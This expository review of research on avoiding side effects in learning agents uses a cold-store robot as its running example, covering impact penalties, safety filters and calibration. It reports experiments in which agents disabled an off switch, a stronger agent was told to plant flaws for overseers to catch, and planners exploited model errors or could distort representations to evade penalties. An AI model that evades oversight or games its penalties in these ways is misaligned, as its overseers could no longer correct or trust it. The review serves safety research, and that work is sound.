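Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less. They tested it on a grid where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof does not guarantee safety, because Mentee could still enter a trap while acting on its own.

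These results concern harm that an agent does while learning, like the cartons that the cold-store robot softened during its curious phase.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether curiosity increases or reduces side effects, researchers would have to compare agents that do their job equally well. Otherwise, a robot that delivers 40 crates a shift might spoil more food than one that delivers 20 just because it opens the door more often.

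In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out that curiosity often helps on tasks where rewards are hard to find, but on easier tasks, curious agents can waste time exploring and do worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Their method adjusts the weight of the exploration reward automatically, which might make it easier to produce agents with equal scores.

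A search of preprints found no study that measures side effects with and without curiosity at equal task performance, although one may exist elsewhere. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar design to compare two language-model agents trained with identical settings, except that one received a small penalty that led it to explore more widely. After its first attempt at an action the environment didn't allow, this agent made 4.65 further attempts at disallowed actions per episode on one set of tests, while the other agent made 9.87. However, disallowed actions aren't side effects, and the agent that explored more also succeeded at more tasks.

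The choice of exploration reward would matter in a proper comparison. *RIDE* (2020) introduces a reward for actions that change the agent's surroundings. After 100 million frames, this reward was still higher than three other exploration rewards, which had faded early in training. It gives the agent a direct incentive to cause side effects, whereas a reward based on disagreement between models stops encouraging an effect once the agent can predict it.

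Researchers could train robots with and without curiosity, and with and without a penalty on spoilage, until all of them delivered the same number of crates per shift. If the argument about weight is right, curiosity should reduce spoilage only among the penalized robots, and might increase it among the others. The researchers could then reward all the robots for spoiling food and measure how quickly each learned to do it.

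## Experiments that penalise side effects without naming the harm

The penalty worked for the crate-carrying robot because somebody had already chosen to penalize spoilage. An owner can't list every harm in advance, so researchers have designed penalties for large changes in general. If these work, the first reading becomes much stronger, because what a curious robot knows about its surroundings could affect its choices without anyone labeling the harms.

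Most of these penalties rely on the fact that damage usually removes options. A robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later, and a robot that spoils food can't deliver it fresh. The penalty therefore depends on how much less the agent could do after its action than it could have done otherwise.

### Relative reachability

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into a *baseline*, which is a state to compare with, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the deviation. Their own measure starts from how easily an agent in state x could get to state y:

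R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes, and R is 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss across all states y when the agent is in state s and not in the baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a model of the cold store tracks only whether each of three shelves holds fresh or spoiled food, which gives eight states. With γ set to 1, R is 1 for every state the robot can reach. While all the food is fresh, the robot can reach all eight states, since it could spoil any shelf. Once one shelf spoils, it can no longer reach the four states in which that shelf is fresh, so d is 4/8 = 0.5. If all three shelves spoil, d is 7/8 = 0.875. An older kind of penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so a robot that had spoiled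 one shelf would have no reason to spare the others.

A poorly chosen baseline can also make an agent behave badly. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back, since it would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures with a *stepwise* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

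To compute this penalty, the researchers calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small environments, and used a perfect simulator to find out what doing nothing would lead to. They estimated reachability from the agent's own experience and treated every other state as unreachable until the agent found a way there. The agent is therefore not penalised for losing an option it never discovered, which is a good reason to have it explore widely before applying the penalty.

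### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) tracks the agent's ability to pursue goals rather than its ability to reach states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them. The hope, as Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, once its designers have worked out what that is.

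The agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal.

In case A, the short route earned the robot 6 and had a 0.5 chance of spoiling stock, while the long route earned 4 and spoiled nothing. Treat each route as one action, and suppose the auxiliary goals are to build a display of fresh cartons and to tidy the loading bay:

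| | Do nothing | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable on the display goal | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Attainable on the tidying goal | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average change | 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 0 | 4.75 | 3.875 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The robot switches to the long route when λ is above about 0.89, although nobody has told it that spoilage is bad. When λ is above 16, doing nothing scores highest, so the robot stays idle. As with the penalty on spoilage, no value of λ helps if the model leaves out freshness.

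AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This mattered when Krakovna and colleagues gave agents the chance to disable an off switch. When the baseline was never having acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The researchers warn that penalizing gains can also prevent desirable changes.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason people care about side effects, which is that they may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do so:

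r(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach goal state i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach i from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

Suppose that after the robot's delivery, its next task is equally likely to be fetching a fresh carton, two steps away, or an empty crate, one step away. With γ = 0.9, the extra reward is β × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855β if the stock is fresh. If the stock has spoiled, the first task is impossible and the extra reward is 0.45β. The short route in case A has a 0.5 chance of causing this loss of 0.405β, so it lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.2025β. The long route is better once this exceeds the 2 points that the short route saves, which happens when β is above about 9.9.

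This reward gives the robot a reason to keep customers away from the fresh cartons, because the robot can't fetch cartons they have bought. The researchers add an imaginary second agent that does nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it, so Nᵢ(s) becomes the larger of the two agents' step counts. If customers would have bought the cartons anyway, the second agent can never fetch one, and the robot gains nothing by interfering. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness. In such environments, the method also produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

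One of its examples closely resembles the cold store. An agent has to open a door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also break the vase, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door. AUP uses this baseline too, so it might not lead a robot already holding a crate to go back and shut the cold store. The 2020 paper instead compares the agent with one that has done nothing from the start and so never opened the door. This baseline restores the incentive to shut the door, but it also led agents to put the vase back on the belt in the 2018 tests.

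The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode in the 2020 experiments. "Reversibility" is a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The last three columns come from puzzles in which boxes can get stuck in corners or against walls.

| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking a vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
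| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked wherever the researchers could run it. The network had to use experience to estimate the distances, and agents that relied on it still caused 12% to 35% of the side effects that unpenalized agents did.

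The methods need different things from a model:

| Method | What the agent has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | How easily it can get from any state to any other, and what would follow if it did nothing |
| AUP | How well it could do on each auxiliary goal after each action, including doing nothing |
| Future tasks | How far each possible goal is from the actual state and from the state that doing nothing would have produced |

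### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for building or removing patterns of cells. Green cells earn it nothing, but they form fragile patterns that are often in its way. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Agents never receive this score during training.

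Agents trained only on points caused 30–50% fewer side effects as they learned to concentrate on their goals, but then the side effects stopped falling, even though the agents kept getting better at the task. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried subtracting a fixed amount for every cell that differed from its starting state. This did badly on levels with spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. The penalty encouraged agents to destroy the new cells because they hadn't been there at the start.

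Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which they produced without choosing what it should be about:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it observed.
2. An autoencoder learned to compress each recorded observation into one number.
3. For a million steps, a network learned how much of this number the agent could accumulate after each action. Making the number high was the auxiliary goal.
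4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm (PPO) without a penalty. The last column describes an agent penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's reward compared with the unpenalized agent | Penalty on every changed cell |
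|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The first and last results are impressive for a penalty with no information about green cells. The middle two are weak. The simpler penalty caused fewer side effects on both of those tasks, but nothing on those levels changes unless the agent changes it, so penalizing every change is close to penalizing the side-effect score itself. That approach can fail badly when the world changes by itself, as it did on the spawner task.

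The results have other limitations. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the first task and tested agents on the same levels used for training. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with its usual settings caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent and earned 98% of its reward. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels. Raising λ made the agent more conservative until it stopped moving. The higher rewards may have little to do with the agent's caution, since the researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide it towards its task.

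The results give only limited support to the idea that a penalty works better with richer knowledge. Compressing observations into 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one usually led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting goals were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also did badly, and the researchers couldn't explain why. But when every episode used a new level, a 16-number encoder looked promising, and they suspect that a single number can't represent so many levels.

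The encoder learned from random actions, not from a curiosity objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity would improve the penalty. Curiosity might help in a building where random movement would rarely keep the door open long enough to warm the store. Wainwright and Eckersley had made a similar suggestion in a footnote, writing that richer estimates of side effects might be possible if agents learned their own approximate simulations of the environment.

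Slow harms would still be a problem. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward 180 steps away counted for 0.97¹⁸⁰, or about 0.4%, of its full value. If the cold-store robot acted once a minute, food that spoiled three hours later would hardly affect the penalty. A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but the agent would then need accurate estimates much further into the future.

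### The same measure with the opposite sign

*RIDE*, by Raileanu and Rocktäschel, rewards an agent for what an impact penalty discourages. It gives this bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

φ is a learned representation, and N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited s′ in the current episode. Suppose φ contains a number for the door and one for the temperature, and a single action raises them by 3 and 4. The length of this change is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the agent earns 5 the first time it reaches the new state in an episode and 2.5 the fourth time. With a minus sign in front, the same formula would discourage it from opening the door at all.

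A measure of change therefore doesn't by itself make an agent careful. The designer chooses its sign, which determines whether the agent uses the knowledge in φ to seek side effects or to avoid them. This supports the second reading's claim that weight has to come from outside the model.

RIDE with its sign reversed would still be a poor penalty. It compares each state with the one before, so it would penalise the robot for warming that would have happened anyway. It would also penalise reversible changes as much as permanent ones. AUP avoids the first problem by comparing each action with doing nothing. It reduces the second because an agent that can easily undo an action can still pursue its auxiliary goals nearly as well.

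### Whether the representation decides what counts as change

One objection to all these penalties is that they only appear neutral, because whoever chooses the representation decides what counts as a change. Suppose a model tracks whether the food on one shelf is fresh and whether the tape on one carton is intact, and the robot can't undo spoiling the food or cutting the tape. Either action puts two of the four states out of reach, so relative reachability is 0.5 for both. If the model tracked only the food or only the tape, it would penalise only that change. Curiosity doesn't solve this, because it can add trivial distinctions to the model as well as important ones.

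Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would correct the imbalance, but it would require the human judgments about harm that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

AUP can penalise some harms that the encoder doesn't track, provided they affect the encoder's output later. Suppose the encoder tracks only how many cartons are on the shelves. If staff throw away spoiled cartons, spoilage lowers the number the robot can keep there, so a good estimate of attainable value falls as soon as the food spoils. The network that estimates this value needs information about freshness, but the goal, which is defined by the encoder's output, doesn't have to include it. Harms that never affect that output still incur no penalty.

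To test how much the representation matters, Turner and colleagues also replaced the trained encoder with a random projection, which adds up the pixels of a shrunken image using random weights. This still removed 48% of the unpenalized agent's side effects on the spawner task. It removed none on the pattern-removal task, and on the first building task it did about as badly as another unpenalized agent. So a penalty can sometimes work with an almost arbitrary representation, but a learned one was usually better. The objection is right that the choice of representation matters, but it doesn't follow that the designer has to know which harms to include.

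Agents could also learn to distort the representation φ. Raileanu and Rocktäschel never train φ on the exploration bonus, because the agent could otherwise increase its bonus by learning representations that lie far apart. An agent that trained φ on a penalty could lower the penalty by learning to represent a warm store and a cold one identically. Turner and colleagues avoided this by fixing the auxiliary network before penalized training began.

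### Inferring what people care about

Some methods, such as the inverse reward design that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, try to infer the missing weight instead of penalizing change in general. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the agent treats the reward it was given as evidence about what its designers wanted. It considers every reward function that would have fitted equally well in the training environment, then acts cautiously where they disagree.

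Suppose nothing in the robot's training environment could spoil. Its training is then equally consistent with a reward of −20, 0 or +20 for spoiled stock. If the robot plans for the worst case, it values the short route at 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −4 and takes the long route, worth 4. It can avoid spoilage without knowing that spoilage is bad, as long as it recognizes spoilage as something new. The same caution would keep it off a new ramp that made deliveries faster. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues note that the method also leads agents to avoid beneficial new states.

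Inverse reward design also assumes that the original reward was correct in the training environment, which could make curiosity harmful. If the robot saw softened cartons in training and the reward didn't account for them, it would infer that the owner doesn't mind them. A robot that had never seen a softened carton would be more careful.

Another approach infers preferences from the state in which people have left the world. Turner and colleagues illustrate a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues with a room containing intact vases. People must have taken care not to break them, so the agent should too. By the same reasoning, a cold store at 4 degrees in a warm building is evidence that somebody is paying to keep it cold.

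Here, knowledge of side effects helps produce the weight. A robot that didn't know the store warms up when the door is open would have no reason to see the low temperature as the result of anyone's effort. But the designer still has to build in the assumption that what people maintain is worth preserving. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) add that Shah and colleagues' method relies on a list of state features and uses the starting state as its baseline. They would therefore expect it to interfere with changes people want, as the agent did with the sushi.

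### When the best action is a large change

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the agent ought to break something. They based their grid on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earned a reward only for reaching a goal quickly. The penalty was a version of AUP that used random goals and counted only losses.

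When a vat with nobody inside stood on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. When the vat held a trapped person, agents without the penalty rescued them in 98.7% of episodes, but only because they smashed the vat to take the shortcut. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%.

Tong and colleagues restored the rescues by adding a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated from how well it could pursue its random goals in that person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and agents also made detours to reach people. The estimates required experience of being stuck in a vat, so the researchers deliberately let the agent get trapped during training. This experience helped the agent recognize the same harm to someone else, but the designers had to decide that the other person's options mattered and give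 them weight.

### Adjusting the weight after each failure

None of these methods tells the owner how large λ should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP so that λ adjusts itself. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be small language models or any other scoring rule. The system chooses the action with the highest

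U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the main agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. After each choice, someone or something reports a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system updates λ:

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the owner will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a shift that spoils the stock raises λ by 0.285 and a clean shift lowers it by 0.015, so 19 clean shifts cancel one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss falls to α or below in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires the baseline action to be harmless and every other action to differ from it in at least one overseer's score.

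In a coding test, ten overseers reviewed the work of a stronger agent that the researchers sometimes instructed to introduce flaws. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions carried a flaw and 29% solved the problem. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.0%, but only 14.3% of the solutions solved the problem. Always choosing the least thorough, unflawed solution would have solved 12%. By contrast, in a text adventure with many opportunities for unethical behavior, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps without reducing the agent's reward.

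The overseers didn't know which flaws to look for, so the penalty doesn't name the harm. But the updates to λ depend on somebody recognizing the harm after it happens. An owner who never checks the cartons would report a loss of zero for every shift, and λ would keep falling. Because the system relaxes when things go well, it also tends to use up whatever rate of harm the owner allows. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

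The λ needed to guarantee safety also depends on what the overseers know. It is at most B/κ, where B is the most any action can gain over the baseline on the main agent's own score, and κ is the smallest total difference between the overseers' scores for a harmful action and their scores for the baseline. In case A, with the long route as the baseline, the short route gains 2. If the overseers' scores for the two routes differ by 0.5 in total, a λ of 4 is enough. If they differ by 0.05, λ may have to be 40, and the robot will also give up many harmless shortcuts.

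## Experiments with safety filters trained on labelled harms

General penalties on change are meant to spare people from specifying what is harmful. Safety filters instead use examples of a particular failure, such as spilled food, that people have labeled. The labels mark the outcome as a harm, and they affect what the agent does because the filter can overrule it. Two of the four conditions remain open: whether the latent encodes the harm, and whether the model predicts it before the agent acts.

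### How a latent safety filter works

The filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) present in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* runs on the latent of a learned world model. A *failure classifier* ℓ, trained on labeled images, turns each latent into a margin, which is negative for failures and positive for everything else. A *value function* V gives the smallest margin the robot would ever reach if it did its best to avoid failure from then on. A *backup policy* picks the action that keeps V highest. The value function satisfies

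V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z is the current latent and z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. The robot learns V and the backup policy from imagined rollouts, so this stage of training causes no new failures. At work, the filter predicts z′ for each proposed action. If V(z′) is at or below a small threshold, the backup action replaces the proposed one.

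Suppose the food in the cold store is at risk above 8 degrees, so the margin is 8 minus the temperature. With the door open, the store warms by 3.6 degrees an hour, and the robot is half an hour away. At 7 degrees, the margin is still 1, but even if the robot turns back at once, the store will reach 8.8 degrees before the door shuts, so V is −0.8 and the failure is unavoidable. The filter has to send the robot back before the store reaches 6.2 degrees.

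Nakamura and colleagues saw the same difference between a failure and an unavoidable failure when a simulated arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. In one recorded run, the value function flagged the failure at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it only at step 28, when they lay flat.

The arm's training reward included a penalty for toppling the red blocks, but without the filter the arm still toppled at least one in 36% of 50 trials. With the filter, that fell to 20%, and the rate of clean lifts rose from 64% to 80%. A penalty lets an agent accept some harm for enough reward, whereas a filter blocks every action whose estimated risk is too high, whatever the reward.

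The researchers trained a filter to keep a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They had 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 of spills, and labeled the failures by hand. One policy had learned a bad grip from demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, and it often spilled about 85% of the candy. The filter cut that policy's failures by 63.6%, and all but one of the remaining spills involved less than 5% of the candy.

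In a further test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on recordings that contained no right turns. The filter then classified states as doomed if only a right turn could have saved the car. The states an agent can reach include escapes from danger, so the gap in the training data made the filter needlessly strict. The researchers caution that even a perfectly trained filter guards against failure only "in its representation of the world".

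### Harms that the camera does not show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested the limits of that representation in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax counted as overheated above 72 °C. One filter ran on a world model that received color images, and another ran on a model that received both color and infrared images. Without a filter, the arm would have left the pan where it was.

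Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the filter with color images alone failed to do so in 85% of trials. The researchers estimated that color images remove 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and infrared images remove 80%. Much of this gap does not show up in plain accuracy. A simple classifier using the color encodings was right 87% of the time, but only 63% when safe and overheated moments were weighted equally.

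On average, the color-only filter intervened before the wax overheated. But this was of little use, because its backup policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. The policy did so because the filter's world model predicted the effects of lifting poorly. In one recorded lift, the model correctly predicted how the pan would look as it rose, but still forecast a failure.

Kim and colleagues also trained a third model that received only color images but had to reconstruct both those and the infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The estimated information about the current temperature did not improve, at 15%, which makes sense because the input was the same. However, the forecasts improved, and the filter erred towards lifting early. The researchers can't say whether the gain came from a better latent or better dynamics, but the model had apparently learned that lifting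 helps without being able to estimate the wax's temperature. By analogy, an owner could fit the cold-store robot with a thermometer during its curious phase and remove it afterwards.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Color images show a spill once it happens, but they don't show whether one is coming. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the image-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. The image-only model was also overconfident, because half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, and without seeing inside it should have put the chance at roughly a half.

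The remedy this time was *conformal calibration*, which sets the alarm threshold from known failures. Kim and colleagues collected the forecasts for 50 pours that did spill and set the threshold so that the filter would miss only about 12% of such pours. The filter then had to block any action with a predicted spill chance of at least 24% when using the model with touch, and at least 2% when using the image-only model.

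Both filters then let 14% of the full bottles spill. With empty bottles, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours and the image-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration can therefore make a filter that lacks relevant information as safe as one that has it, but the robot gets much less done. Using a heavier penalty to compensate for a forecast that underestimates the harm involves the same trade-off.

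### Harms that the latent leaves out

No sensor in the color-only wax experiment recorded the temperature. An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera plainly shows, and a filter downstream can't bring it back. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Let E(x) be the latent of state x, and let r(E(x), u) be the filter's verdict on action u:

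1. If E(x) = E(x′), then r(E(x), u) = r(E(x′), u).
2. So if u is safe in x and harmful in x′, the filter is wrong about one of them.

The proof covers anything computed from the latent and the action, including value functions and monitors of the model's own errors, so a better classifier doesn't help. A second encoder that reads the original image might help if the image contains the missing fact.

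Exact matches between latents are rare, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a harmful one. If 40 of 100 recorded safe actions share a cell with a harmful one, the overlap is 0.4. A filter that treats every action in a cell the same way must then block at least those 40 to stop every recorded harm. A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is a way to compare latents and doesn't set a minimum number of blocked safe actions for every possible filter.

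Their experiment used a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze, visible to the camera but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during five pushes or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared three places to put the safety labels:

- In the first design, the world model trains without labels, and a classifier learns to read hazards from the planner's latent.
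- In the second, the labels also enter the world model's training, so that the planner's latent has a reason to keep the block.
- In the third, the world model stays as it was, and a separate encoder learns from the labels alone.

To test whether each latent kept information about the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same action. Only the block's position differed, making the action harmful in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the harmful action and accepts the safe one. All figures in the table are proportions.

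| | Planner's latent | Latent trained jointly with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Goals reached with the filter on | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

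The planner's latents effectively left out the block. Latents for the two scenes in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those for unrelated scenes. The planner's filter refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116.

Conformal calibration had set every filter to accept about 2% of hazards, and each one did. But that rate is an average over hazards from the walls and the block. The filter on the planner's latent met it by accepting very few of the wall hazards, while it accepted 15% of the block hazards. An owner who checked only the overall rate would have found nothing wrong. In the cold store, a filter could likewise pass its test by catching collisions while missing spoilage.

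Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The safety encoder's filter kept the success rate at 72% and cut these contacts to 6% and 1%. The other two filters were about as good at preventing contacts, but they stopped the planner before it reached most goals.

The world model was trained to predict its next latent and to infer actions from pairs of latents. Inverse-dynamics features can, in principle, omit whatever isn't needed to identify the action, and in this experiment the latent measurably omitted a visible hazard. The experiment also shows that adding labels to the training loss may not be enough. However, the separate encoder had a different architecture and a much smaller latent, which could explain part of the gap. The results for the first two designs come from one training run each,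 and Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment.

If the latent does keep the relevant features, people can specify the harm after all training is over. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user does this by showing the robot an image of what to avoid. The filter is trained in the world model's simulations, with randomly chosen images from the model's recordings each treated in turn as the failure. A real arm sweeping clutter off a table could then avoid one area in one run and a different area in the next, and the filter did about as well as filters trained for a single constraint.

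This is good evidence for the first reading, since knowledge that served no purpose in training became useful once somebody marked the harm. But similarity between raw latents often didn't match what the user meant, so Agrawal and colleagues had to train an extra network, with labels, to bring out the features that matter for failures.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A forecast that is right on average can still mislead when a planner searches it for the best option. Suppose every route through the building has a true spoilage chance of 0.3, and the robot's model is equally likely to forecast 0.1 or 0.5 for each, independently. A filter with a limit of 0.2 stops a randomly chosen route half of the time. But a planner that can check five routes finds one that passes in 31 cases out of 32, and the route it then takes is three times as risky as forecast.

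*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes this as a general hazard of optimization, which can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A robot that ignores spoilage has no reason to prefer routes with low spoilage forecasts, so its search doesn't favor underestimates. Once a penalty or filter favors low forecasts, the search begins to select routes whose spoilage the model underestimates. A curious robot has more routes to search, which makes this worse, but its forecasts may also be more accurate.

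Calibration doesn't automatically correct for this. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending the guarantee to a planner's proposed actions for future work. The backup policy also searches for the action with the highest predicted safety.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that drives into a forbidden region that its world model's training data barely covers. The model then predicts that the car will jump to a safe place that the data covers well, so a filter that relies on the model would treat entering the forbidden region as a way to reach safety.

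Their remedy is to count unfamiliarity as a failure. They measure it much as Plan2Explore does, by the disagreement u among several networks. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where ε is a limit on disagreement, set from held-out recordings of familiar behavior, and κ is a positive scale. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a transition with u = 0.8 gets a margin of −0.3, however safe the classifier rates it. The value function then looks ahead to avoid unfamiliar territory as well as labeled failures.

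Seo and colleagues compared filters on a simulated task in which an arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three without bringing down the top one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labeled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
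| Labeled failures and unfamiliarity | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but counting random noise as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Using both signals prevented a third of the failures that remained with labels alone, but it also led to far more interventions. The last row shows that the measure should ignore noise, because a filter that can't distinguish ignorance from chance refuses too many actions, just as a naive curious agent gets stuck watching a television that shows random images.

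Disagreement between the networks reveals gaps in their knowledge only about things the latent represents. If the latent leaves out temperature, the networks can agree perfectly about the next latent while the food spoils. The proof about merged states also applies to this filter.

Plan2Explore rewarded the agent for the same kind of disagreement that triggers the backup here. Seo and colleagues suggest combining the two uses by rewarding the agent for uncertainty, to gather data that would improve the filter.

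### Curiosity under a safety constraint

None of the filters so far used a model trained by curiosity. All the recordings for the maze and most of those for the Skittles came from random actions. People steered the arm to collect the wax data, and the recordings for the block stack came from an agent trained on that task. The results are still relevant to curious agents, but to different degrees.

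Findings about what an encoder discards probably apply to curious agents trained with the same representation loss. However, a curious agent might have hit the block more often, which would have made the block more useful for predicting the ball's movement. Findings about missing experience, such as the car that never turned right, are better evidence of where curiosity could help. The agent would still need a way to explore without doing the harm that the filter is meant to prevent.

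*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) takes up that problem directly. The agent has a known cost function, which might charge 1 for every collision, and a budget d that the total expected cost may not exceed. It also keeps a set of world models that are all consistent with its experience so far. In its first phase, it chooses the policy π that solves

maximize E[ Σ ‖σ(s, a)‖ ] subject to J(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible model f

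Here σ(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about what action a will do in state s, and J(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π if model f is right. The agent explores whatever it is uncertain about, but it may only try what even its most pessimistic model allows. In the second phase, it stops exploring and pursues the task reward under the same constraint.

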